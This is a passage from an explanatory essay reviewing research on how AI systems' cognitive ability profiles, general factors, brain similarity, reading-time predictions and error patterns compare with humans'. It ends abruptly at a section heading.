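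## How the abilities of current AI systems compare with a human profile

A match between cognitive profiles is the easiest kind of human-likeness to test. Psychologists have been writing tests of memory, reasoning and perception for more than a century, and AI systems can take many of them. If the first capable systems had human-like profiles, their results relative to people's would be roughly even across the different kinds of test. The results of the systems tested so far are very uneven. These systems know far more than any one person, but they scored zero for forming new long-term memories in the best-known attempt to measure their abilities.

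### How to build a profile

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, sets out a plan for comparing AI systems with humans. It divides human cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

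The evaluators first give the system a variety of tasks for each faculty. They keep these tasks private so that the answers cannot be in its training data. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large, representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The system's score for each faculty is the percentage of these adults it outperforms.

Percentiles make different abilities comparable. A score of 80% on a memory test can't be compared directly with 60% on a reasoning test, but if the first is higher than 30% of people's scores and the second is higher than 90%, the system is weak in memory and strong in reasoning. Some unevenness is normal in people. Someone at the 80th percentile in reasoning may be at the 40th in memory, so a machine's profile can be uneven and still be within the human range.

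This is still mostly a plan. Burnell and colleagues illustrate it with profiles of hypothetical systems and report large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

### Scores on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) scored two AI systems in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Each of ten broad abilities is worth 10 points, which they divide among narrower ones. They adapted the tasks from tests for people. For example, in one task the system must recall an address mentioned earlier in the day, and in another it must identify which of several flat patterns cannot fold into a given cube.

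| Ability (maximum 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

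GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and none for storing memories. Its 4 points for retrieval were also unevenly spread. Both models earned 4 out of 6 points for producing ideas and words from memory fluently, but none of the 4 points for accuracy, because they made things up so often.

GPT-5's total of 57% is a score against a list of abilities, not a percentage of a person's intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues did not compare it with a sample of people, and they point out that 100% would require mastering every ability on the list, which is more than a college degree guarantees. The score for each ability is also capped at 10, so a competent adult and a Fields medallist would both get 10 for mathematics. The scores therefore measure how far a system falls short of people in its weak areas, but not how far it surpasses them in its strong ones.

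The weights are also a choice, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that the people who adapted the theory's tests and weighted the scores for AI need to disclose their choices, even though the theory itself predates language models. Here the weights make only a modest difference. GPT-5 would score 63% if memory storage were left out and 52% if it were counted twice. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend looking at the profile, because a system could reach a total of 90% while remembering nothing from one day to the next.

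*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) sets out a version of the theory with sixteen broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, including smell, touch, the sense of one's own movements and physical dexterity. Moravec thought bodily skills would be the hardest for machines, so leaving them out makes the profile look more human than it otherwise would, even though it is reasonable not to test a chatbot's sense of smell.

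A single score can also depend heavily on how the evaluators give the test. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero for adaptation, their term for inferring an unstated rule from feedback. Their example task is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number, hears only "right" or "wrong", and has to notice when the rule changes. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) gave a version of this test to ten models, including GPT-5. More models reached the human range on this test than on either of the other two they used.

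Prunty and colleagues measured the profiles of six Google and OpenAI models using 19,535 questions from existing benchmarks. They had two language models rate, from 0 to 5, how much of each ability every question demands. They then worked out each system's level from the questions it passed and failed, much as one might estimate how high an athlete can jump from the bars they have cleared. Because questions that demand one ability often demand others, they merged their original list of abilities into eight groups.

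On average, the six systems were strongest in factual knowledge, with a level of 5.6, followed by social cognition and language at about 4. They were weakest in planning and simulating actions (2.0), reasoning about how to use things to reach a goal (1.2), and object permanence (0.3), the understanding that things still exist when out of sight. These levels should be interpreted with some caution because a 4 in one ability isn't equivalent to a 4 in another, no people took the test, and the estimate for object permanence was hard to separate from the estimates for other abilities. However, the percentages of correct answers agree with the lower end of the ranking. The systems correctly answered 46% of the questions involving object permanence and 65% of those involving social cognition.

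The six profiles also had nearly the same shape. Performance varied much more between abilities than between systems, although Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the newest, was well ahead in planning. This is roughly what we would expect from the inheritance and selection arguments. The systems do best at what people often write down and what chatbot users notice, and worst at what people learn as infants and rarely need to put into words.

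### Memory and learning after deployment

The score for storing memories is zero because using a language model of this type does not change the numbers inside it, so each new conversation starts from the same place. Hendrycks and colleagues describe two common ways around this. A developer can give the model a very long text to read at the start, including everything it needs to know about the work so far, or connect it to a search tool that fetches documents from a database. The researchers call these workarounds "capability contortions", because a strength in one area covers for a weakness in another. Rereading everything takes a lot of computation, and they argue that it fails for tasks that build up weeks of context. They suggest adding a module that keeps adjusting the model as it gains experience.

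GPT-5 is no longer a current model, and its successors may not score zero. Hendrycks and colleagues still list only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the website for their framework. In 2026, Haznitrama and colleagues still had to give models a record of their earlier moves in their two multi-turn tests, because the models kept no record themselves. Burnell and colleagues named learning that year as one of the faculties that lack adequate tests.

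Whether newer systems have overcome the weakness also depends on what counts as memory. If an AI agent writes notes on its work every evening and reads them every morning, Burnell and colleagues would give it credit for whatever the notes allow it to recall, because they test the whole system, including any built-in tools. Hendrycks and colleagues would call the notes another contortion. A diary similarly helps a person with severe amnesia a great deal with appointments, but they can't learn to play the violin from it.

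Haznitrama and colleagues tried to separate remembering information from using it. In one of their tests, the participant opens boxes one at a time to find hidden tokens, and loses marks for going back to a box that cannot contain one. People averaged 0.90 out of 1 without a record of their moves and 0.98 with one. The models always had the record, but some still scored close to zero on the harder setting when the boxes appeared only in a picture. The researchers conclude that people have trouble holding the information, whereas models have trouble manipulating it.

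Their own results suggest a simpler explanation. In one case, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when it received a written description along with the picture. The description added no information and required the same reasoning, so most of the trouble was probably in reading the picture. On a test of abstract patterns, people got 81% right with pictures and only about 44% with a symbol version, while the models generally did better with text. Only eleven people took the box test and nine the symbol test, but the difference between text and pictures was consistent across all three tests the models took.

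### What a general factor is

People have uneven profiles too, but their abilities are related, which is why Spearman proposed a general factor. Several researchers have looked for one in machines. An invented example shows what they calculate. Five models take three tests, with these results:

| Model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| B | 60 | 70 | 50 |
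| C | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| D | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| E | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The first step is to correlate each test with every other. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means they have no linear relation. In this table, every pair of tests correlates at 0.7.

The next step is to find the weighted total of the three tests that varies most from model to model. This is the first principal component. When $K$ tests all correlate with one another at the same positive value $r$, every test gets the same weight, and the share of all the variation that the component accounts for is

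$$\rho_1 = \frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}$$

Here it is (1 + 2 × 0.7) / 3, or 80%. Factor analysis in the strict sense counts only the variation the tests share and gives 70% for the same table. Most people would conclude from either figure that the models have a strong general factor.

But without models D and E, the general factor disappears. Each of the other three models is best at a different test, and every pair of tests correlates at −0.5. The factor came entirely from D and E, which were better at everything, perhaps because they were newer or larger. The calculation doesn't show that the three skills depend on a common ability inside any one model.

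### General factors in AI scores

In people, the first component typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in a set of mental tests. The figures for language models are higher. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation in the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. Haznitrama and colleagues found one that accounted for 75% in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), a smaller, earlier analysis of 29 models and 27 tasks, found three factors instead of one.

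Ilić and Gignac preferred to call what the models share "achievement" rather than intelligence, because it resembles acquired knowledge and skill. They saw little evidence of fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with new problems.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, asked whether the general factor changes over time. He collected the scores of 39 models released from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks, although more than half of the possible scores were missing. He then divided the models into four periods and calculated the first component for each period using four tests: general knowledge, school arithmetic problems, competition mathematics and coding.

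| Period | Models with all four scores | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer attributes the rise and fall to how companies built their models. In the second period, they were all making networks larger and training them on more text, so every ability improved together. Later they began to specialise, and the last period includes the first reasoning models, such as o1. If he is right, the abilities of AI systems are diverging as they improve.

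The last figure, 64%, is weak evidence because it comes from only four models. Krakauer checked some of the other results by shuffling the scores on each test among the models, which removes any real relation between the tests. With seven models and four tests, about one shuffle in twenty produced a first component of 64% or more. With four models, chance would produce such figures more often. The 64% is therefore compatible with a weaker general factor, an unchanged one or none. Krakauer also says that the second factor he sees in that period is unconfirmed.

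Saturated tests are another problem. When every new model scores between 88 and 92% on a test, the differences are partly luck and partly mistakes in the answer key. Luck on one test doesn't predict luck on another, so the correlations fall even if nothing about the models has changed. Several of the tests in this analysis were close to their ceilings by the last period.

The models are not independent subjects either. Krakauer's 39 models come from seven organisations, and successive models from one company usually share much of their training data and many methods, so eight models may provide no more information than three or four unrelated ones.

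The decline between the two middle periods is better supported. With a fifth test added, on graduate-level science, the first component's share fell from 92% to 77%, with seven models in each period. Both periods are short, so general progress over time can't explain much of the difference, but two or three unusual models could. The first component's share also stays above 90% when Krakauer runs a single analysis of the original four tests, adding models in order of release.

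He also removed the first component from the scores. On the five tests, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and he takes this as a sign that models gain one skill at the expense of another. But the calculation alone would produce nearly the same result. When five tests contribute about equally to a component, removing it makes each model's remaining scores add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above average on one test has to be below average on others. The correlations then average about −1/4 for any set of models. The positive correlations that remained between competition mathematics and graduate science, and between school arithmetic and coding, are more interesting because removing the component pushes every pair toward a negative correlation.

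### What the factor measures

General progress creates part of the general factor, as it did with models D and E in the invented table. Krakauer estimated how much by subtracting the average improvement over time from every score. The first component then accounted for 77% of the variation on his five tests, down from 90%, and every pair of tests still correlated positively. Something other than the date must therefore make some models better than others across the tests.

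Model size is the obvious candidate explanation, because companies release large and small models in the same month and the large ones are usually better at everything. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, analysed benchmark results from a public leaderboard and found that the dominant factor appeared to be a proxy for model size. When Kearns used a statistical model that separates size from ability, the dominant factor disappeared and the fit improved.

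If psychologists tested people aged four to forty as one group, every ability would correlate with every other, because older children are better than younger ones at nearly everything. The general factor would be very large and would mostly reflect age. Psychologists avoid this by comparing people of the same age, but the studies of AI mostly pool weak and strong models, which is roughly like testing four-year-olds with adults. This alone could explain why the general factor accounts for a larger share of the variation in machines than in people. The studies also use different methods (Krakauer used principal components, the others factor analysis) and different numbers of tests, and the number of tests changes that share even when the correlations stay the same.

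In *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?*, Zan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) left out the large models and found much less unity. They compared how 37 benchmarks rank 52 models with fewer than 10 billion adjustable numbers each, and grouped the benchmarks that rank them in similar ways. Tests based on school and university exams formed one group, and two mathematics tests agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.86. But three summarising tests ended up in three different groups, and a test of social common sense had correlations of only 0.20 and 0.06 with two other common-sense tests.

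Zan and colleagues say that a person who understands a text well can usually analyse and summarise it too, whereas understanding, analysis and summarising form separate groups in the models. This is a real difference if it holds up, but they assumed the human pattern rather than testing people. Their summarising tests also mix Chinese and English, so a model trained mostly on one language could do well on one test and badly on another for that reason alone. The result covers only small models, and the groups changed in models with 10 to 20 billion parameters.

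A group of AI systems could have a general factor as strong as the human one without having human-like profiles, because the factor describes how members of a group differ, not the pattern of abilities within each member. The six systems that Prunty and colleagues tested have nearly the same lopsided profile at different overall levels, and a group like that produces a strong general factor. An ability at which every system scores zero has no effect on the factor, because its scores don't vary. For example, leaving out long-term memory, where GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score zero, would not change a factor analysis of the two.

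### Whether human tests are valid for machines

All these comparisons assume that a test measures the same thing in a machine as in a person. Reddy (2025), in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, rejects this assumption altogether. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory summarises the performance of people, who have bodies, forget things and can keep only a few items in mind at once. Reddy thinks applying it to language models is a category error.

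Reddy marked the answers of several leading models in two ways. One gave credit only if the answer matched the expected words exactly. The other used a language model to judge whether the answer contained the right idea. Across 1,800 answers, the two sets of marks had a correlation of only 0.175, and Reddy concludes that human tests and language models are incompatible.

The evidence does not support this. Exact matching is a bad way of marking because it gives no credit for a full sentence about Paris when the expected answer is the single word "Paris". It would penalise a person who answered in full sentences just as much. The results for general knowledge are also contradictory. Reddy's abstract reports exact-match accuracy as both near zero and 100% for every model. The tables have 100%, while the judge's marks for the same questions range from 25 to 62%. An answer that matches the expected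 words must contain the right idea, so at least one of the two marking systems probably went wrong. Reddy instead calculates that eight models would all get perfect marks by chance about once in 10<sup>120</sup> attempts. This makes guessing implausible, but the models may simply have known the answers. On the reasoning questions, where the marking seems to have worked better, the two methods correlated at 0.685.

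A language model's high test score can be misleading because its training may have included similar questions, and because high scores need not go together with wider abilities as they do in people. Prunty and colleagues point out, for example, that a model may pass a test of whether it understands people's beliefs by recognising the type of question, and then fail in a situation nobody has written about.

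Researchers can check what each test's scores correlate with in machines, and Haznitrama and colleagues have begun to do so. Across ten models, the average score on their three tests correlated at 0.86 with ordinary benchmark results. Scores on the abstract pictures had almost no correlation with general benchmark results (0.09) but a high one with ARC-AGI-2, a later version of Chollet's grid puzzles (0.87, from only six models). If these figures hold up with more models, the picture test measures something specific in machines too, close to what it is supposed to measure in people. This pattern would not appear if giving human tests to machines were a category error, so whether a human test is valid for a machine looks like an empirical question with different answers for different tests.

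### What an uneven profile rules out

The evidence is against the claim that AI will at first share human types of intelligence, if this means that the first capable systems have the same balance of abilities as people. No healthy adult knows as much as GPT-5 while being unable to remember the previous day. Only very large errors in the tests could account for this difference.

The claim would still fail if we didn't count systems with such gaps as capable and applied it only to the first system to reach the human level in everything. Burnell and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that beats the median person in all ten faculties. If developers built such a system from today's language models, it would presumably keep their knowledge, which already far exceeds anyone's. None of its abilities would be below the human level, but some would still be far above it. To get a human-like balance,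 the developers would have to hold back the strongest abilities while the others caught up, and they have no obvious reason to do that.

An uneven profile is much weaker evidence about the other versions of the human-start claim. People with severe amnesia also have very uneven profiles. Their language and reasoning are normal, but they form almost no new memories, and nobody concludes that they reason by inhuman methods. Burnell and colleagues deliberately measure what a system can do, not how it does it. Two systems at the 90th percentile in reasoning might have nothing else in common, and a system with a very strange profile might solve the problems it can handle just as people do.

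Some evidence also suggests that profiles have become more human-like in certain respects as systems have improved. GPT-4 scored zero in four of the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, and GPT-5 in only one. Haznitrama and colleagues compared which versions of their tests were hard for people and which were hard for each model. One person's pattern of difficulty typically correlated with another's at 0.79. GPT-5's pattern correlated with people's at 0.72 and Gemini 3 Pro's at 0.79, while the other eight models had correlations near zero or below. Ten models and eleven people are too few to establish a trend with much confidence. Hendrycks and colleagues also cap each score at 10, so their table would show improvement in weak abilities but not gains beyond the cap in strong ones.

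## Whether resemblance to humans falls once systems pass human accuracy

According to the divergence claim, systems become less like people as they pass human performance. Ability profiles are a poor test of this because many scores stop rising near the human level. Researchers have instead given people and machines the same pictures or sentences and compared their responses item by item. They have tested whether a network's internal activity predicts brain activity, whether the words to which a language model assigns low probability are the ones that slow readers down, and whether machines and people make mistakes on the same pictures. In most of these studies, resemblance rises as systems improve and then stops rising, and in some it then falls.

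### Vision networks and the brain

A network that recognizes objects turns each picture into long lists of numbers, one list per layer. In the early 2010s, Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that these numbers predict the responses of neurons in monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, a part of the brain involved in recognizing objects. Networks that recognized objects better also predicted these responses better, so it seemed that engineers might end up explaining the brain's visual system just by building better products.

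To measure this kind of brain similarity, researchers record a neuron's response $y(x)$ to each picture $x$, along with the numbers $\mathbf{z}(x)$ in one layer of the network. Using some of the pictures, they find the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$ that make

$$\hat{y}(x) = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{z}(x) + b$$

as close as possible to the neuron's responses. The score is the correlation between $\hat{y}$ and $y$ on the remaining pictures. Since a neuron doesn't respond in exactly the same way twice, researchers often divide the score by the highest value that this noise allows.

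Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) report in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that more accurate networks used to be more similar to the brain but are now less similar. Their first evidence comes from Brain-Score, a public leaderboard for networks as models of the brain. Brain similarity rose with accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, until networks got about 70% of the photographs right, then fell as accuracy increased further. At the peak, the best network explained about half of the variation in neurons' responses.

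People submit networks to Brain-Score under pseudonyms, so it is often unclear how the networks were trained. Linsley and colleagues therefore tested hundreds of networks from a standard library, using recordings from monkeys that looked at different parts of natural images. An earlier experiment, in which five people spent a year labelling ImageNet photographs, had measured human accuracy. The library included 111 networks that were as accurate as people and four that were more accurate. Brain similarity again rose and then fell as accuracy increased. EVA-02, a 2023 network that was more accurate than people, matched the neurons no better than MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019.

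Linsley and colleagues also compared which parts of a picture matter to people and to networks. In an online game called ClickMe, people taught a virtual student to recognize objects by marking the most informative parts of each photograph. For each network, the researchers mapped how much a slight change in each pixel would affect its decision. The closest-matching network's maps captured about half of the variation in people's maps, but the match dropped steeply in more accurate networks. Some of these relied on backgrounds, textures or watermarks. The two kinds of map don't measure quite the same thing, since people marked what they thought was important and may be wrong about what their own vision uses. But different people's maps agreed closely, which is hard to explain if they were only guessing.

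### A plateau or a decline

The main evidence against a decline comes from Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*. They compared more than 600 vision networks with eight sets of brain data, three from monkeys and five from people. Brain similarity increased with the amount of training and then levelled off in all eight. They describe the increase with the curve

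$$S = E - A\,(X + 10^{\lambda})^{-\alpha}$$

where $S$ is brain similarity, $X$ is the amount of training data, computation or network size, and $E$ is the level at which the curve flattens. The other symbols are constants that they fitted to the results.

When $A$ and $\alpha$ are positive, this curve can approach $E$ but never turn downwards, so a good fit doesn't rule out a small decline. The individual networks provide better evidence. Gokce and colleagues fitted the curve to a series of networks they had trained in a controlled way, then checked it against networks from the library that Linsley and colleagues used. The library networks followed the same curve, although many were much larger or trained differently. In the controlled series, more accurate networks were also more similar to the brain, with only small differences among the most accurate.

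One of the eight datasets contains the monkey recordings behind the Brain-Score result, so different neurons alone don't explain the disagreement. It may come from the choice of networks. In a controlled series, accuracy rises because the networks are larger or trained on more data, whereas the more accurate networks in a library or on a leaderboard are also newer and differ in many other ways. Linsley and colleagues looked for a feature, such as size, design or training data, that could explain the differences among their more accurate networks, but did not find one.

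Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment between Brains and AI*, used a different measure and found that resemblance increases with performance. Their method checks whether pictures that produce similar activity in a network also produce similar activity in a person's brain, without fitting any weights. Brain similarity correlated with ImageNet accuracy at 0.53 across 594 vision networks, and with an overall benchmark score at 0.89 across 36 language models. The gains in similarity became smaller as performance rose. In networks they followed through training, brain similarity increased before performance did, and they suggest that this similarity may be a necessary step toward higher ability.

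A correlation across hundreds of networks doesn't rule out a decline among the best few, because the weak and middling ones have most of the influence on it. In the language result, the people in the scanner looked at photographs, while the language models received written captions of them. The correlation of 0.89 therefore concerns how models and brains represent the content of a scene, not how they read.

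For vision, the combined evidence supports a plateau in resemblance to humans better than a general decline. Linsley and colleagues did find a decline in particular comparisons, but the broadest set of brain data shows little sign of one. Both groups of researchers agree that making networks more accurate no longer makes them much more like the visual brain.

### Larger language models and reading times

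People read predictable words faster than unpredictable ones. Researchers measure how unpredictable a word is by its surprisal,

$$S(w_t) = -\log_2 P(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1})$$

where $P$ is the probability that a language model gives to the word $w_t$ after reading all the words before it. A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1, and a word with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10. To compare a model with readers, researchers first predict the reading time of each word from simple facts such as its length and its position in the sentence. They then add the model's surprisal and see how much the prediction improves.

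For years, models that were better at predicting the next word also gave better predictions of reading times. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the opposite in 17 newer models from three families. In each family, the smallest model fit reading times best, and the fit got worse with each larger model. This was true for 181 people who pressed a key to see each word of a story and for ten people who read newspaper editorials while a camera tracked their eyes. The larger models predicted reading times that were too short for nouns, adjectives and names, because they gave these words higher probabilities than readers' behaviour would suggest.

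Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, followed eight models of different sizes through training to find out when the reversal happens. The models saw the same text in the same order, about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Most fit human reading times best after about two billion tokens, then fit them less well as training continued. At the best point, model size made no systematic difference. By the end of training, the larger the model, the worse its fit. The amount of training text therefore seems to be the main cause, while larger models have more capacity to make use of it.

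Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, attribute the reversal to memory. Many readers don't know the next word in "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", but a large model gives a high probability to "Tupelo". An English-speaking child has met at most 100 million words by age 12, while Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion, 150,000 times as many. Models can also store long passages after a few exposures, and they forget much less than people do.

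Models have a better short-term memory too. A language model can refer back to any word in a text of many thousands of words as easily as to the previous one, so it can use a mention of onions many pages ago to predict the word again. Readers struggle with "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt" because they lose track of which animal did what. They also stumble over "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb. Surprisal from large models predicts much less trouble with such sentences than people have. In several experiments that Oh and Linzen review, limiting a model's access to earlier words made its predictions more like readers'.

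This is the clearest case in which passing human ability could itself cause the divergence, because a model that correctly predicts words that surprise people must give those words higher probabilities than people do. But the best fit comes at two billion tokens, which is twenty times as much language as a 12-year-old has seen, and Oh and Schuler did not measure when each model became better than people at predicting words. The decline may therefore not start when models pass human ability.

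### What the eyes respond to

A later result suggests a different cause. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, tested much simpler predictors. An n-gram model estimates a word's probability by counting short sequences of words in a large collection of text. A one-word model uses only how common the word is, and a two-word model also uses the previous word. In eye-tracking data from 470 people, these two models generally had the highest correlations with reading times. Using more of the previous words made the match worse.

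Michaelov and Levy then followed a series of language models through training. The models' surprisal matched reading times best at about the point where it was closest to the surprisal computed from the simple counts. Models learn these short patterns early and later replace them with predictions that depend on the whole text. The reversal would then occur because reading times follow simple statistics and the models' predictions stop doing so.

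Reading speed is one reason to expect this. People usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word before moving on, and the eyes need some of that time to prepare the next movement. Michaelov and Levy estimate that the eyes start preparing to leave a word no more than 450 milliseconds after first landing on the previous word. The brain is typically still activating the previous word's meaning 300 to 500 milliseconds after the reader sees it, so the eyes often have to move on before the reader has fully understood the sentence so far.

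The two explanations differ on how well a model with exactly the knowledge and memory of an average reader would predict reading times. If superhuman memory causes the mismatch, this model should predict them very well. If the eyes mostly follow short patterns, it might still do worse than an n-gram model, because it would use all of its understanding for every prediction. Limiting a model's access to earlier words improves the fit, but both explanations predict this, so the result doesn't favor either one.

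Larger models may also contain predictions that match readers well but don't reach the output. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, calculated surprisal from the inner layers of 21 models by skipping the later layers and applying the model's final step early. In the larger models, the best inner layer matched human data at least as well as the smaller models did. The best layer depended on the task. When people pressed a key for each word of a set of stories, surprisal from the first fifth of the layers improved predictions of their reading times about three times as much as surprisal from the last fifth. When people read the same stories but had to choose each next word from two options, which takes longer, the last fifth improved predictions about twenty times as much as the first.

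This fits the argument about timing, since quick responses match early layers and slow ones match late layers. *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026) describes similar findings from later studies. But a larger model has more layers, so it is more likely that one of them will fit well by chance. Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, avoided choosing the best layer after seeing the results by calculating how deep in the network most of the change in each word's surprisal occurred. Readers were slower on words whose surprisal settled in late layers than on equally surprising words whose surprisal settled in early ones. The effect was small and varied between eight collections of reading data, but it disappeared when Riccio and Maturo shuffled the order of the layers.

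The reading-time reversal is therefore well supported for models' final predictions, but it is weaker evidence that large models process language less like people. They may go through a stage that resembles quick human reading and then continue processing.

### Language models and the brain

Brain recordings don't show the same reversal with size. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues, 2025) compared 22 models with the brain activity of three people who each listened to ten hours of audiobooks. Early layers best matched the brain's early response to a word, and deeper layers matched its later response. Across nine of the models, the correlation between a layer's depth and the time of its best match averaged 0.99.

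They also tested eight models that differed only in size. The correlation between depth and timing rose from 0.44 in the smallest, with 14 million parameters, to 0.96 in the largest, with 12 billion. Overall brain similarity also rose, and both measures levelled off in the biggest models. But these models fit reading times worse as they get larger, so whether larger models look more human-like depends on the measure.

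Additional training text seems to matter less for a language model's similarity to the brain after an early point. According to studies that López-Cardona and colleagues review, models trained on 100 million words, roughly as many as a child experiences, are almost as similar to the brain as models trained on billions. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an analysis of 34 stages of training, in which brain similarity peaked between two and eight billion tokens and then levelled off or declined. That similarity followed the models' grasp of the rules and patterns of language, not their ability to use language to achieve goals.

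This last result limits what we can infer about intelligence from a plateau. The scans in such studies mostly concern the brain's language areas, which Mahowald and colleagues distinguish from the areas for reasoning. Once a model has learned grammar, further progress in mathematics or planning may have little effect on its match with the language areas, so its reasoning could become more or less human-like without much change in the score.

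In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) tried removing brain similarity from small language models to see whether it does anything useful. They trained the models further to keep predicting words well while making their internal activity useless for predicting the brain scans of people reading the same text. A control group of models had the same training with the scans shuffled so that they no longer matched the text.

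Both groups remained equally good at predicting words, but the models that had lost brain similarity did worse across more than 200 tests of grammar, meaning, reasoning and other language skills. The difference was clear for two of the three kinds of model. For the third, GPT-2, it narrowly missed statistical significance with one set of scans (p = 0.055) and was inconsistent with the other, where the training had removed less of the similarity. Merlin and Toneva also trained models to become more similar to the brain, and those models' language skills improved.

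Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain similarity is necessary for language competence. A more cautious reading is that brains and these models use some of the same information about language, and that removing it makes the models worse at language. Even that is evidence against the idea that models share this information with brains by an accident of training. We can learn little from the experiment about systems beyond the human level, because its largest model had only about a billion adjustable numbers and a much stronger system might do the same tasks in other ways.

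### Error consistency

A comparison of mistakes needs no brain scanner, but it has to allow for accuracy. Two observers who each get 95% of the pictures right will agree on about 90% of them even if their mistakes have nothing to do with each other. Error consistency corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of pictures on which both observers are right or both are wrong. $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share that we would expect from two unrelated observers with the same accuracies, $p$ and $q$:

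$$c_{\text{exp}} = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

For example, suppose a person and a model each name eight out of ten pictures correctly. Then $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68, and the result depends on which pictures they got wrong:

| Mistakes | Both right or both wrong | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|
| The same two pictures | 10 of 10 | 1 |
| One picture in common | 8 of 10 | 0.38 |
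| No pictures in common | 6 of 10 | −0.25 |

Accuracy still affects error consistency after the correction. If the model gets nine pictures right and misses one of the two that the person missed, error consistency is 0.62, the highest possible score for a model with nine right answers. If the model gets all ten right, error consistency is zero, as it is for any perfect system, whatever methods it uses.

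Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, used this measure to test 45 vision models, ranging from older image-recognition networks to recent chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They studied Gestalt grouping, the way people organize what they see into wholes. In the task that measured both accuracy and error consistency, the models had to identify 80 objects, such as a bear or a truck, from solid black silhouettes, choosing from 16 possible answers. Ten people had done the same task in an earlier study.

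The people got 71.9% right on average, and error consistency between pairs of them averaged 0.489. Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than the people. Thirty of these had lower error consistency than the human average, typically about 78% of it. The other four reached the human average: GPT-5.4 (0.54), GPT-5.4 Pro (0.49), GPT-5.5 (0.51) and Claude Opus 4.6 (0.59).

At first sight, this looks like strong support for the divergence claim, since nearly nine out of ten superhuman models were less consistent with people than people were with one another. But the claim is about change, so the superhuman models have to be compared with the weaker ones. Averaging the scores that Athreya and Malladi report gives this pattern:

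| Model's accuracy | Number of models | Average error consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Below the human average | 11 | 0.28 |
| Above the human average but below 80% | 16 | 0.41 |
| 80% or higher | 18 | 0.40 |

None of the 11 weaker models reached the human level of error consistency either. Models became more consistent with people as they approached human accuracy, and then the average plateaued, despite what the paper's title suggests. The limit that high accuracy places on error consistency doesn't fully explain the plateau, because an observer who gets 85% right can still have an error consistency of about 0.62 with one who gets 72% right, well above what most of the models achieved.

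The four models that reached the human level show that high accuracy and human-like errors can go together, but they don't establish a trend towards such errors. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 came after Opus 4.6 and were slightly more accurate, yet they scored only 0.33 and 0.39. The scores are also imprecise because they are based on 80 silhouettes. Scores for pairs of people varied widely too, from 0.15 to 0.81.

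### The choice of measure

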